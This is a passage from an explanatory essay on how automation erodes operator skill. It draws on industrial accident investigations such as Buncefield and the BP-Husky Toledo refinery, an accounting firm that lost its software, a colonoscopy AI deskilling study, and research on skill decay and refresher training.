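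Tank 912 began receiving petrol at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December. At 3:05 a.m. its level gauge stuck, so the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The three alarms connected to the gauge could not sound because they used the same reading. An independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it wasn't working either. Petrol overflowed from 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:01 a.m., injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody.

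The switch had a lever for testing, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The manufacturer had not explained the padlock's purpose, and the installers apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Nobody at the depot knew its purpose either, so the second protection failed even though the depot tested the switch periodically.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor. They knew how to deal with the fault when they noticed it, but they did not enter it in the defect log, partly because the gauge soon seemed to be working again. The operations manager did not know how often it failed. Fixing the gauge without logging the fault made the problem less visible to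 the people who could have had it investigated.

The supervisors may not have looked at the frozen level reading that night. They could fully view only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. They generally relied on alarms to know when to act.

The supervisors also lacked the information to do the arithmetic that was possible at Texas City. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank would have gained about 1,400 cubic metres of petrol between 3:05 and 5:37, nearly a quarter of its capacity. But another site controlled that pipeline, and the supervisors could not see its flow rate. They could estimate it from how fast the tank was filling, but their only measure of that was the gauge that had stuck. Nobody told them when the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

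An alarm that detected a mismatch between the tank's level and its filling data might have helped. The regulators say that later versions of the system could detect this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says Buncefield already had a similar function, which compared a tank's intended movement with its actual movement, but operators had apparently not been using it as intended. If that is right, the depot needed to make better use of software it already had.

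At shift change, supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for handover, though they knew this time was unpaid. The handover form covered only one of the three incoming pipelines, and it wasn't the one filling Tank 912. On the night of the accident, supervisors seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank.

Workload made this worse. Throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and with overtime some supervisors worked 84 hours in seven days. Head office was supposed to provide engineering support but gave little. One supervisor had asked for a backup to the independent switch because he no longer trusted the gauges. The failure came mainly from broken equipment and missing information, and workload contributed to both. The clearest gap in knowledge concerned the padlock.

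### Toledo, 2022

In a later accident, automation gave operators more information than they could use. On 20 September 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. According to Chemistry World, more than 3,700 alarms had gone off in the preceding 12 hours, about one every 12 seconds. The alarms distracted operators and delayed their response to the critical ones.

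The control-room operators faced a disturbance that the basic control system could not handle, which engineers call an abnormal situation. AIHA's *CSB* (2024) recounts that their decisions allowed liquid to overfill a vessel that normally held only vapour. Automatic safeguards did not stop the liquid from spreading, and two employees released the vessel's contents to the ground, where the vapour ignited, according to EHS Daily Advisor.

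The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists four safety issues: overflow prevention, management of abnormal situations, alarm floods and learning from incidents. Operator competence is relevant to the second, but none of the four suggests that operators had lost skills they once had. The Board reports that the refinery has since rewritten its alarm rules and now measures alarm floods daily. Fewer alarms would help any crew, however well trained, so these changes would not show whether this crew could have controlled the upset without the alarm flood.

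### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that systems relying on the same data can fail together. At Buncefield, one stuck gauge disabled the display and three alarms at once, and an AI system that used the same gauge to diagnose faults or write the log would probably also have reported a steady level. Longford shows the risk of relying on remote experts. A firm may move its engineers off site because software sends them data, but they can't question a reading they never receive, and they no longer hear operators' concerns.

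AI could also have helped. At Texas City, a program could have used simple arithmetic to compare the flows in and out of the tower and warned the operator hours before the tower overflowed. These accidents are therefore not an argument against automation in general. At Buncefield, a better program would have been less useful unless somebody had also connected it to the pipeline's flow meter.

AI may fail in less obvious ways than these older systems. A gauge that shows exactly the same level for two and a half hours while a tank is filling looks suspicious to anyone who sees it. A language model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong reading, and an operator may need more knowledge to reject that explanation than to notice a flat line. The older accidents can't show how often this would happen.

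### Why accident reports are weak evidence of lost skill

None of the accidents at Longford, Texas City and Buncefield provides good evidence of deskilling. To establish that, investigators would have to show that the people involved, or their predecessors, could once have caught the fault and that automation had taken away the work that maintained this ability. They were trying to explain each accident, and they usually had no record of what operators could do ten years earlier.

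Investigators also mostly see the occasions when people failed. Texas City is a partial exception because the refinery had kept computer records of earlier startups. The liquid had risen above the gauge's range in 14 of the previous 18 startups without causing this kind of disaster. The investigators concluded that the crew's departures from procedure were common practice. Without the records, the high level on the day of the accident might have looked like the mistake of an unusually careless crew.

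Successful responses are recorded less often, but the same report includes one. In February 1994, staff overfilled another tower on the same unit, and a large amount of flammable vapour escaped from the vent stack. Operators shut the unit down and sprayed the area with water. This shows that a crew could respond effectively to an overfilled tower once the vapour was visible, but not that it could detect the overfilling when a reading was false. The investigators do not say how experienced those operators were.

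It is also easy to blame an explosion on "lack of expertise" afterwards, when everyone knows which reading mattered. Companies may prefer to blame individuals. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported that Esso repeatedly blamed workers at Longford, particularly the control-panel operator, but that the Royal Commission rejected this. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's final report on Texas City stressed that staff had not followed procedures. Federal investigators agreed that the crew had departed from procedure, but attributed this to outdated instructions, poor training and managers who had tolerated the same departures for years.

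A claim about missing expertise is more convincing if it specifies the missing knowledge and shows how it would have changed what someone did. Longford comes closest to meeting this standard, because a man who had learned about the danger elsewhere recognised it. At Texas City, the missing calculation is specific enough to test, but an exhausted operator running three units might not have done it even if he had known how. The investigators identified training, fatigue, staffing and the display as contributing causes, but they could not test whether changing only one of them would have prevented the accident.

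Several reports about one accident may not independently confirm each other. The Victorian coroner relied on the Royal Commission's findings, a summary of the prosecution's case and the sentencing judgment, so the coroner's agreement with those sources is weaker evidence than it appears. At Buncefield, the regulators who explained the accident had also investigated it for the criminal case.

Plants could collect some of the missing evidence by logging every fault that a person catches, including those that take a minute to fix. Each entry would record what the person noticed, whether the software had flagged the fault, and how the person knew what to do. At Buncefield, 14 entries about the same gauge would have shown managers that the supervisors were catching a fault the depot should have repaired.

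## Evidence of deskilling in automated workplaces

Accident reports rarely show whether people had lost a skill. To find out, researchers would have to test experienced staff without their software, both before a plant automated and several years later, and compare them with similar staff who had kept working by hand. Without that comparison, a fall in performance could equally come from staff cuts, ageing or worn equipment.

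Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a study that would link records of the work people do to repeated tests of how well they catch errors unaided. They cite examples of weaker unaided performance from medicine and aviation, but conclude that neither shows whether a change in practice was the cause.

Evidence from plants is more directly relevant but weaker, because it consists mostly of what operators, engineers and trainers say about skill. Neither of the two main accounts, one from an oil company and one from a pair of factories, includes tests of the same operators before and after automation. The claim that automation has deskilled them therefore rests on experience and argument.

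### What people in plants report

In *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, Burress, Grigoleit and Silva, Chevron employees who work on training and human factors, discuss refinery console operators, who run groups of process units from control-room screens. They say that overseeing an automated task that needs little active control often deskills operators in the long term. Operators who passively watch for changes may also become worse at recognising and preventing upsets.

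They say this is because upsets have become rare. An operator may by chance go a long time without meeting a particular emergency, and so get little or no practice in handling it. The three are practitioners and give no test scores. Their worry deserves attention because they work closely with operators, but they were also describing a simulator programme that their company was introducing to solve the problem.

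The programme could produce better evidence. Its simulator records how far an operator lets critical readings, such as pressure or level, drift outside their limits during an emergency. Burress and colleagues use these records more to judge the training than the trainee. If a refinery kept them for each operator over ten years, it would have much of the missing data.

Between late 2019 and early 2021, Vegter, Blok and Wesselink studied daily work for *Process industry disrupted* at a chemical plant where researchers were still developing a data-analysis tool and a pharmaceutical plant that had recently introduced one. The pandemic kept visitors out, so operators carried a tablet around the site and explained their work over video. Four of the six companies approached declined to take part, so the two that agreed may have been unusually open about their problems.

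One engineer said that in a shift of 30 operators, perhaps four or five really understood the process. He thought the others reasoned from past experience with the equipment. The low number could reflect deskilling, or it may never have been higher, since nobody knows what it was twenty years earlier. It is also one engineer's opinion of other people's work. An operator who has learned that a certain pump malfunctions on cold mornings may still catch the fault without being able to explain it.

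The interviews are more informative about what engineers want operators to do. An engineer said that people at the control panel should let the plant run itself and change nothing unless something stops or looks abnormal. This is almost exactly the job Bainbridge warned about, in which operators act only in the hardest cases. An engineer also recalled suggesting that software produce the list of about twenty checks that the panel operator usually wrote out. The operators were attached to their list, so the engineers didn't automate it. He found this funny, but the list may have been one of the things that made operators look at the plant.

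At the pharmaceutical plant, the new tool probably could not have deskilled many people because they had mostly stopped using it. A senior operator said he was the only one who still logged in. The tool had once emailed him a warning that the acidity in a tank was changing, before the regular monitor showed a problem, and he thought this was great. But it needed a second screen, and he couldn't watch that screen for eight hours. Researchers who study deskilling therefore need to check whether the software replaced any work, not just whether the plant bought it.

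### A firm that lost its software

The most detailed study of what happens when an organisation loses an automated system comes from accounting. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants kept records of other companies' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery, and calculated how much value these lost each year.

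The work is harder than it sounds because the loss of value a company records in its accounts can differ from the loss it reports for tax. Suppose a machine loses €10,000 of its value a year in the accounts but €25,000 in each of the first two tax returns. The gap is €15,000 after one year and €30,000 after two, and the accountant has to keep track of it. Otherwise, the figures stop matching and the source of the error becomes difficult to find.

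In 2008 the firm introduced software that did these calculations and produced finished tax reports. It worked very well for seven years. Then senior managers moved everything onto one standard accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. The old software had always recorded the differences between the two sets of figures, but after the switch nobody did. One accountant said they hadn't really known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier to correct the figures.

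Nobody had noticed the loss of skill earlier, mainly because the software was reliable. Before 2008, the tax agency had often queried errors and unclear items in the accountants' reports. After that, the queries almost stopped. This was an improvement, but each query had also made somebody work out where a number came from. When the agency did ask a question, one accountant copied the software's suggested answer.

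The firm had taken precautions. It appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, and the software provided explanations of its calculations. The accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one of them recalled not paying attention during the internal training because the software already handled the rules. Managers encouraged the others to attend outside courses but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew. The trained accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

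Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as two loops that reinforce each other. In the first, software makes a task easier, so people pay less attention to it and their skill declines. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to rely on the software. In the second, the software improves the firm's results, so managers see no need to enforce training, and staff pay still less attention. Neither loop produces a warning while the software works.

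Managers can also let skill fade on purpose. In Gan and Gan's economic model, an organisation foresees the loss and accepts it because practice costs money and the software is usually right. The accounting firm does not fit this model well, because the head of the unit was surprised when she asked an accountant about the source of some numbers and learned that it was the software's report. Firms could therefore lose skill through inattention as well as by choice, but only those that chose to would have a plan for losing their software.

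The study has weaknesses as evidence of deskilling. It consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, starting in November 2016, after the software had gone. Nobody had tested the accountants before 2008 or in 2015. They also wanted their automated functions back, so they had a reason to stress how hard the manual work was. Still, their managers gave similar accounts, and the balance sheets did contain errors.

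The case also mixes deskilling with something closer to never-skilling. One accountant, with 15 years at the firm, had known the work well but grew unsure of how to do it. Two others had joined the department around the time the software arrived and never learned the difficult parts.

By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skill was clearly rising again. They had worked out the old software's method from client files and spreadsheets, studied the tax rules, attended newly compulsory training, and written manuals. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. The manager may be right about the benefit, because seven years of saved work could easily outweigh some painful months. The trade-off would be different in a chemical plant, where an operator might have only twelve minutes of cooling left.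 An accountant can correct last year's balance sheet with a consultant's help, but the operator would have no time to relearn a lost skill.

The study's most useful suggestion for plants may be what to watch for when skill is hard to measure. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say managers should check whether staff know what the software is doing, whether they keep their own knowledge up to date and whether they examine the software's output before passing it on. For example, a maintenance manager could ask an engineer why a pump job is scheduled for Tuesday. If she can only answer that the software put it there, he has a possible sign of deskilling well before the software fails.

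### What happened in colonoscopy

The best measurement of unaided performance comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves, so the doctor is a little like an operator with a diagnostic display.

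In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

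| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age of patients | 62 | 59 |
| Share of patients who were men | 38.0% | 45.4% |

The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients; at the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small or very large.

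Days were randomly assigned to AI or no AI, but the comparison of detection rates before and after AI was introduced was not randomised. Anything else that changed at the four centres that winter might have lowered the rate. The later patients were younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, which should have raised the rate. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over or under 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. Because the adjustment used only two age groups, patients of 61 and 85 counted as the same age, so age may still explain some of the drop.

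Workload is another possible explanation. The doctors did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second (648 without AI and 734 with it), even though the second count excludes the first 100 examinations at each centre. If the same doctors saw that many more patients in a similar amount of time, they may have been tired or hurried. Withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, would help to show whether they rushed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays the criticism that the study did not report it.

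They also relay the objection that if doctors had lost skill, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced adenomas should have fallen significantly, and neither did. This objection is weaker than it seems, because adenomas per examination did fall by about a fifth, roughly as much as the detection rate, though with more statistical uncertainty. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall at all, but these growths are rare, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a drop of nearly half. The data therefore cannot show whether doctors missed more of them.

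Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over 27 years, and they still examined patients without AI on many days. They may instead have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and searched less actively without AI. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was part of the cause. If he is right, the remedy might be to change how doctors search on AI-free days, and more training in recognising adenomas would do little. To distinguish lost skill from less active searching, researchers could show doctors recorded examinations and tell them in advance that no software will help. If the doctors then found as many adenomas as before, they would still have the skill.

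Later work has not settled whether AI deskills doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, concludes that doctors learned rather than lost skill, and calls the result reassuring. That study ran for three years at a single centre, with AI in half of the examination units. Three years is long enough for doctors to learn from the marks on the screen, whereas the Polish study may have measured them while they were still adjusting. But like the Polish study, it was observational, and its one centre may have unusual doctors or habits. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports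 better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, though results for trainees may not apply to experienced doctors.

The effect found in the Polish study could be larger or smaller in a control room. Operators may go years without doing a task by hand, while the doctors in the study went at most a few days, so operators have more opportunity to lose skill. But an operator who misses a falling flow finds out when the reactor warms up, whereas a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Operators may therefore get more reminders to stay alert, unless the automatic controls hide the fault first.

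### Why surveys can't settle it

Surveys are poor evidence of skill, because people have little chance to notice that they have lost a skill they never need. They do cost less than tests, and they give firms a rough idea of what people worry about. A survey of the accounting firm in 2014 would probably have found no problem. One accountant said afterwards that she had "no worries whatsoever" about relying on the software, and the team leader said the firm had not recognised that skills could be lost.

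Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Margondai and colleagues describe one in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. They might have thought less because they trusted it too much, or because the task was easy and the AI was usually right. The survey recorded how people remembered their own thinking and did not test what they could do without the AI.

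Surveys of managers provide even less direct evidence of deskilling. Chemical Industry Journal's *The best AI deployments in chemicals need humans in the lead* reports a Boston Consulting Group finding that chemicals and machinery firms planned to retrain fewer than 15 per cent of their staff over the coming year, against 55 per cent in software. The gap may mean that industrial firms were neglecting skills, or that AI had not yet changed most of their jobs. These figures cover training plans and don't measure how well operators can handle a problem such as a stuck valve.

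### When automation makes a job harder

There is good reason to think that automation often raises the skill a job requires. At the pharmaceutical plant that Vegter and colleagues studied, a machine took over counting cells from the operators. The senior operator said the work had become lighter, but operators still had to install the probes, verify them and check that they measured correctly. He added that new technology generally demanded more skill than older colleagues were used to. A manager at the chemical plant said that operators had always fixed leaking pipes themselves, and now they also had to cope when a computer program crashed. The manager said each operator would also have more responsibility, because fewer people would be walking the rounds.

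Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite Shoshana Zuboff, who studied computerisation in pulp and paper mills and other workplaces in the 1980s, for the observation that analytical skills grow when technology replaces older skills. *Tasks to Activities*, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, predicts that the trend will continue, with process operators doing fewer tasks alone and more work jointly with engineers, maintenance staff and AI. This forecast fits what the two factories reported.

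Older tools also give some grounds for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills. They also cite a combined analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither finding transfers easily to a control room. Schools that allow calculators usually still teach arithmetic, while an automated plant tends to drop the equivalent manual practice. Older people with healthy minds may also find technology easier to use.

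Both sides can be right about the same job, because the effect depends on which tasks the software removes. The table gives an invented example of an operator's 40-hour week, with each task rated for difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Task | Difficulty | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording readings and making routine adjustments | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Diagnosing problems in the process and the software | 4 | 12 | 32 |
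| Controlling the reactor by hand | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Before automation, the average difficulty of an hour's work is (26 × 2 + 12 × 4 + 2 × 5)/40, or 2.75. Afterwards it is (8 × 2 + 32 × 4)/40, or 3.6. The job has become harder on average, and the plant could reasonably ask for better-qualified applicants and pay them more. But the operator has gone from two hours of manual control a week to none. If the software had also taken over the diagnosis and left only readings and routine adjustments, the average would have dropped to 2 and the deskilling would have been obvious.

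The two hours barely affect the average, but they may determine what happens when the automatic controls fail. More diagnostic work might preserve some of the necessary knowledge, since an operator who spends all week working out why temperatures drift will understand the reactor better than one who copies readings. But it won't give him a feel for how far to open a valve. Airline pilots can show the opposite pattern. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation retained their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

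Qualifications, pay and job descriptions reflect the average level of skill, so a plant that judges its operators by these would see only the improvement. To detect the loss, it would have to list the few tasks an operator must be able to do when the software is unavailable, and record when each operator last did them.

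## How unused skill fades and how practice keeps it

People keep some parts of a skill for years without using them and lose other parts within weeks. If the plant's list shows that an operator last controlled the reactor by hand eighteen months ago, that date alone doesn't show whether he could do it now. A plant therefore needs to know which parts of the skill to practise and how often.

Psychologists call this loss skill decay. To study it, they teach people a task, keep them away from it for a while and test them again. These experiments give cleaner evidence than most studies of automated workplaces, but the participants are usually students or soldiers and the break from the task is usually short.

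### What fades first

At the chemical plant, an operator who has to restart the cooling-water system after a failure uses several kinds of skill. He needs manual skill to open a valve without making the pressure swing. He has to remember procedures, such as venting air from the pump before starting it. If the pressure doesn't build, he has to diagnose the cause. Throughout, he relies on a mental model of how flow, heat and the reaction affect each other.

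Manual skills seem to last well. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of older research on skill retention, describes a 1972 experiment in which people controlled a simulated spacecraft and then went without practice. Their continuous steering declined only moderately for three months, but they performed procedures much worse after one month, with another sharp drop at four. An earlier experiment on instrument flying also found greater losses in procedures than in steering.

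Part of the explanation may be that people can correct a clumsy movement but not a step they have forgotten. An operator who opens a valve too far sees the pressure rise and closes it a little. Small declines in memory also add up over a long procedure. If the chance of remembering each of 13 steps falls from 99 to 95 per cent, and the steps are independent, the chance of remembering all of them falls from 88 to 51 per cent.

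A 1998 quantitative review by Arthur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. As Gan and Gan summarise it, people lose skills they don't use, and lose them faster when the task is cognitive or depends on accuracy than when it is physical. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots' hand flying outlasted their thinking skills, which fits this pattern. The evidence comes from aviation, but it suggests that an operator's smooth control could mislead a plant supervisor. An operator may bring a tank smoothly to the wrong level because he has forgotten which level the procedure calls for.

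The pattern has exceptions. Gawron cites a 1976 review which concluded that people retain procedures as well as continuous control skills, once the organisation of the task is taken into account. In a 1978 experiment on a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings, people showed no significant loss after 70 days. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that people retain meaningful and well-organised tasks better. An operator who knows that trapped air can stop a pump from moving water has a reason to remember the vent, and may remember it longer than one who learned it only as step four.

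People retain facts well, so a written exam is a poor check on whether someone can still do a job. An operator might explain a restart procedure perfectly and still miss steps when he has three minutes to carry it out.

There is less direct evidence on diagnosis and mental models. Klostermann and colleagues report that people who had learned how the parts of a system interact performed accurately after a period without practice and could deal with new situations. People who had drilled a procedure kept it longer but could not necessarily adapt it. As Bainbridge pointed out, operators need to understand the system when no written procedure fits. That understanding can go out of date even if they forget nothing, for example if the plant has replaced a heat exchanger since they last diagnosed a fault.

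### Why people relearn quickly

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) starts from a psychological theory that people keep what they have learned but can lose access to it. Newer memories compete with older ones, and recalling a memory makes it easier to find again. An operator who has spent a year learning the menus of a new control system may therefore struggle to recall the old manual restart, even though the memory is still there.

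If that is right, relearning should be faster than learning, and it usually is. Gawron cites a 1972 review in which people typically returned to their former level in less than half the trials they had first needed. In a 1971 study, commercial pilots' performance declined for about five and a half years after they qualified, but they regained their proficiency with 25 minutes of ground instruction and 90 minutes in the air.

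A crew that starts up the reactor once every two years can rehearse the week before and will probably recover most of the skill it has lost. Emergencies leave no time to rehearse, so a plant should keep emergency skills ready all year. It can let many other skills fade and refresh them before a planned job.

How well someone first learned a skill matters as much as how long they go without practising it. Several of the reviews that Gawron summarises call initial learning the best predictor of performance after such a break. According to one of them, the amount people forget depends mostly on time and hardly at all on how skilled they were to begin with. Suppose two operators score 95 and 75 on a restart exercise and both lose 20 points in a year. The first still scores 75, which may be good enough, while the second drops to 55. Other experiments in the same literature found that better-trained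 people also lost less, which would widen the gap between the two operators.

### The start-up experiments

The most relevant experiments on refresher training for industrial plants come from the Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, where Annette Kluge and her colleagues use a simulated wastewater plant. Trainees have a few minutes to start it up by completing 13 steps in the right order and at the right time. For example, they open one valve to a set flow, wait until a tank holds 200 litres, and open the next valve. Later they switch on a heater and wait for 60°C. If they do all the steps correctly, the plant separates the wastewater into water and purified gas, and the amount of gas is their score. They also have to report the level of another tank every 50 seconds, much as operators have to monitor the rest of a plant during a start-up.

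Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, ran two experiments with 68 people each. In the first, one group practised the start-up again and another had to show they could still do it. Both refreshers preserved the skill, though the demonstration took more mental effort. In the second experiment, people either rehearsed the procedure in their heads and on paper or took a knowledge test. They remembered the procedure but had lost some of their ability to carry it out.

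Frank and Kluge then ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students and a different version of the task. The first used the fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, students had to finish with one of two sets of further steps, depending on the temperature of two heaters. In the third, they had to watch another tank during the start-up and carry out a short second sequence if its level went too high or too low.

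The students trained for two hours in the first week. They explored the plant, practised with a manual and then did four start-ups without help. A week later, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour, and a fourth had none. The practice group did four more start-ups and could use the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt at starting the plant, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. The third group did what Frank and Kluge call symbolic rehearsal. They put the steps in order, filled in gaps, labelled valves and looked for errors in a written sequence, but didn't run the plant. In the third week, everybody had to start the plant without help.

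| Refresher in week 2 | Mistakes in week 3, fixed sequence | Mistakes, sequence with a choice | Mistakes, two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice (four start-ups) | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test (one start-up) | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Each percentage is the average share of all possible mistakes that students made. Across the three experiments, students who had any refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice worked better than the skill test. The skill test and symbolic rehearsal did not differ detectably. This surprised some advocates of testing, because in many classroom experiments people remember material better after a test than after further study.

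Gas output fell much further than you would expect from the mistakes alone. On the fixed sequence, students without a refresher averaged 337 litres in the first week and 83 in the third. When they had to choose between two endings, their average fell from 396 litres to 19. These figures somewhat exaggerate the forgetting because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four attempts in week one with the first attempt in week three, though an operator in a real emergency also gets only a first attempt.

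The version with a choice is the closest to a real disturbance, since the right action depends on what the plant is doing. Refreshers also had their least certain effect in this version. Together, they did not clearly reduce mistakes compared with no refresher (p = 0.085), because only practice made much difference. Students who had taken the skill test produced more gas than those who had practised (160 litres against 106), but the results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

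The practice group did four start-ups with a manual and the test group did one, so the practice group may have done better simply because it had more practice. Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher, because it takes less time. A plant could use both by having an operator try the procedure once without help, to find out what he has forgotten, and then practise it with the manual until he gets it right.

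All the participants were novices, and the researchers excluded 14 who had not learned the task well enough in the first week. Frank and Kluge say plants cannot use their results to predict what happens after months or years. They expect work experience to slow skill loss but not prevent it, because recent time on the task matters more than years in the job.

Stress also makes monitoring worse. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 76 students performed the fixed start-up again after two weeks. Shortly beforehand, half of them had to give a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 in front of an unfriendly panel in white coats. A refresher improved their performance. Stress did not reduce the amount of gas they produced, but it made them worse at checking the tank.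 An operator restarting a unit while managers stand behind him may therefore complete the steps but stop watching a level elsewhere.

### What the wider research adds

Klostermann and colleagues reviewed 58 studies, published between 1972 and 2019, on complex tasks in dangerous industries. They concluded that any refresher seems to be better than none and that even a short one slows the loss of skill. The average gap between training and testing was about 17 weeks, and the longest was three years. The review mapped a varied literature without combining the results into one estimate, so it does not show how often a plant should train its operators. Only 28 per cent of the studies focused on process industries.

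Some results would be useful to someone designing a course. In one experiment, watching videos of good and bad performance during the months without practice did not slow the loss of skill, but it did help people handle a new situation. In another study, the skill that faded most despite practice was a simple, standardised one that the operators had the most experience with, so managers would probably have left it off the training plan.

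Experience also affects which refresher works. In its press release on the review, Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022) advises that less experienced employees gain more from practical exercises than from rehearsing a task mentally, and that experienced employees benefit more from thinking about how parts of the process interact. A new operator might therefore spend an hour repeating the pump restart, while a veteran works out why the pressure is falling in an unfamiliar case.

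Klostermann and colleagues found evidence that crew members become worse at coordinating with each other, beyond what each of them forgets individually. They found no study of refresher training for whole teams on complex tasks of this kind. This gap is important because a control-room operator usually needs someone outside to close a valve and report back.

In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested refresher training in the chemical industry. In their first field trial, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality. They made fewer errors, responded faster and performed better in emergency scenarios. In the second, 45 people took part in three short game-like sessions at work, designed to improve how teams communicate and share tasks. They used these skills more afterwards and were more aware of them.

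These trials matter because they took place under real working conditions and one of them dealt with teamwork. But they are small, and with 24 trainees, a few people having a good day can noticeably change the result. Trainees also haven't worked long enough for their skills to fade. In the teamwork trial, some of the improvement may have come from people learning what the assessors were looking for. The trials make it reasonable for a chemical firm to try short refreshers, but they don't show that an operator will still respond well two years later.

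Kluge co-wrote the start-up experiments, the review and the chemical trials, so they are not independent evidence. The case for practice would be stronger if another group repeated the experiments with experienced operators and a gap of a year. But much other research, including decades of military and aviation studies, also supports the claim that practice slows forgetting.

### Rules that force people to practise

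US regulations require nuclear reactor operators to practice regularly. Under *Conditions of licenses*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time worker's quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job, including a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers.

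The plant may have changed while the operator was away. He may remember every procedure but not know, for example, that a valve has been sticking since March. The tour and handovers address this problem, which memory tests miss.

But an operator can work shifts without using a particular skill. The definitions in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* require an operator to hold a post on the shift crew that requires a licence, and to carry out its duties. A quiet night at steady power counts as much as a night with a difficult start-up, so an operator could meet this requirement for years without handling an emergency.

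Other parts of the rules fill that gap. The requalification rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, require each operator to handle the plant's controls as part of on-the-job training. Gan and Gan add that operators must also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. Each operator must pass an operating test every year and a written exam every two years, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The licensing test includes a plant walkthrough and a practical part, which can take place on an approved simulator. Candidates must also show they can work within a control-room team, according to eCFR.

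This combination is sensible, because each requirement catches something the others would miss. But the retention experiments give no reason to prefer seven shifts to five or ten. A yearly test also seems infrequent for an emergency procedure if people can forget much of a procedure within months, though more frequent training between tests would make that less worrying.

Gan and Gan report that US airline pilots may not serve unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Pilots also need to fly by hand between take-off and landing, but the Federal Aviation Administration mostly relied on encouragement for this. In 2013, citing an increase in handling errors, it encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training.

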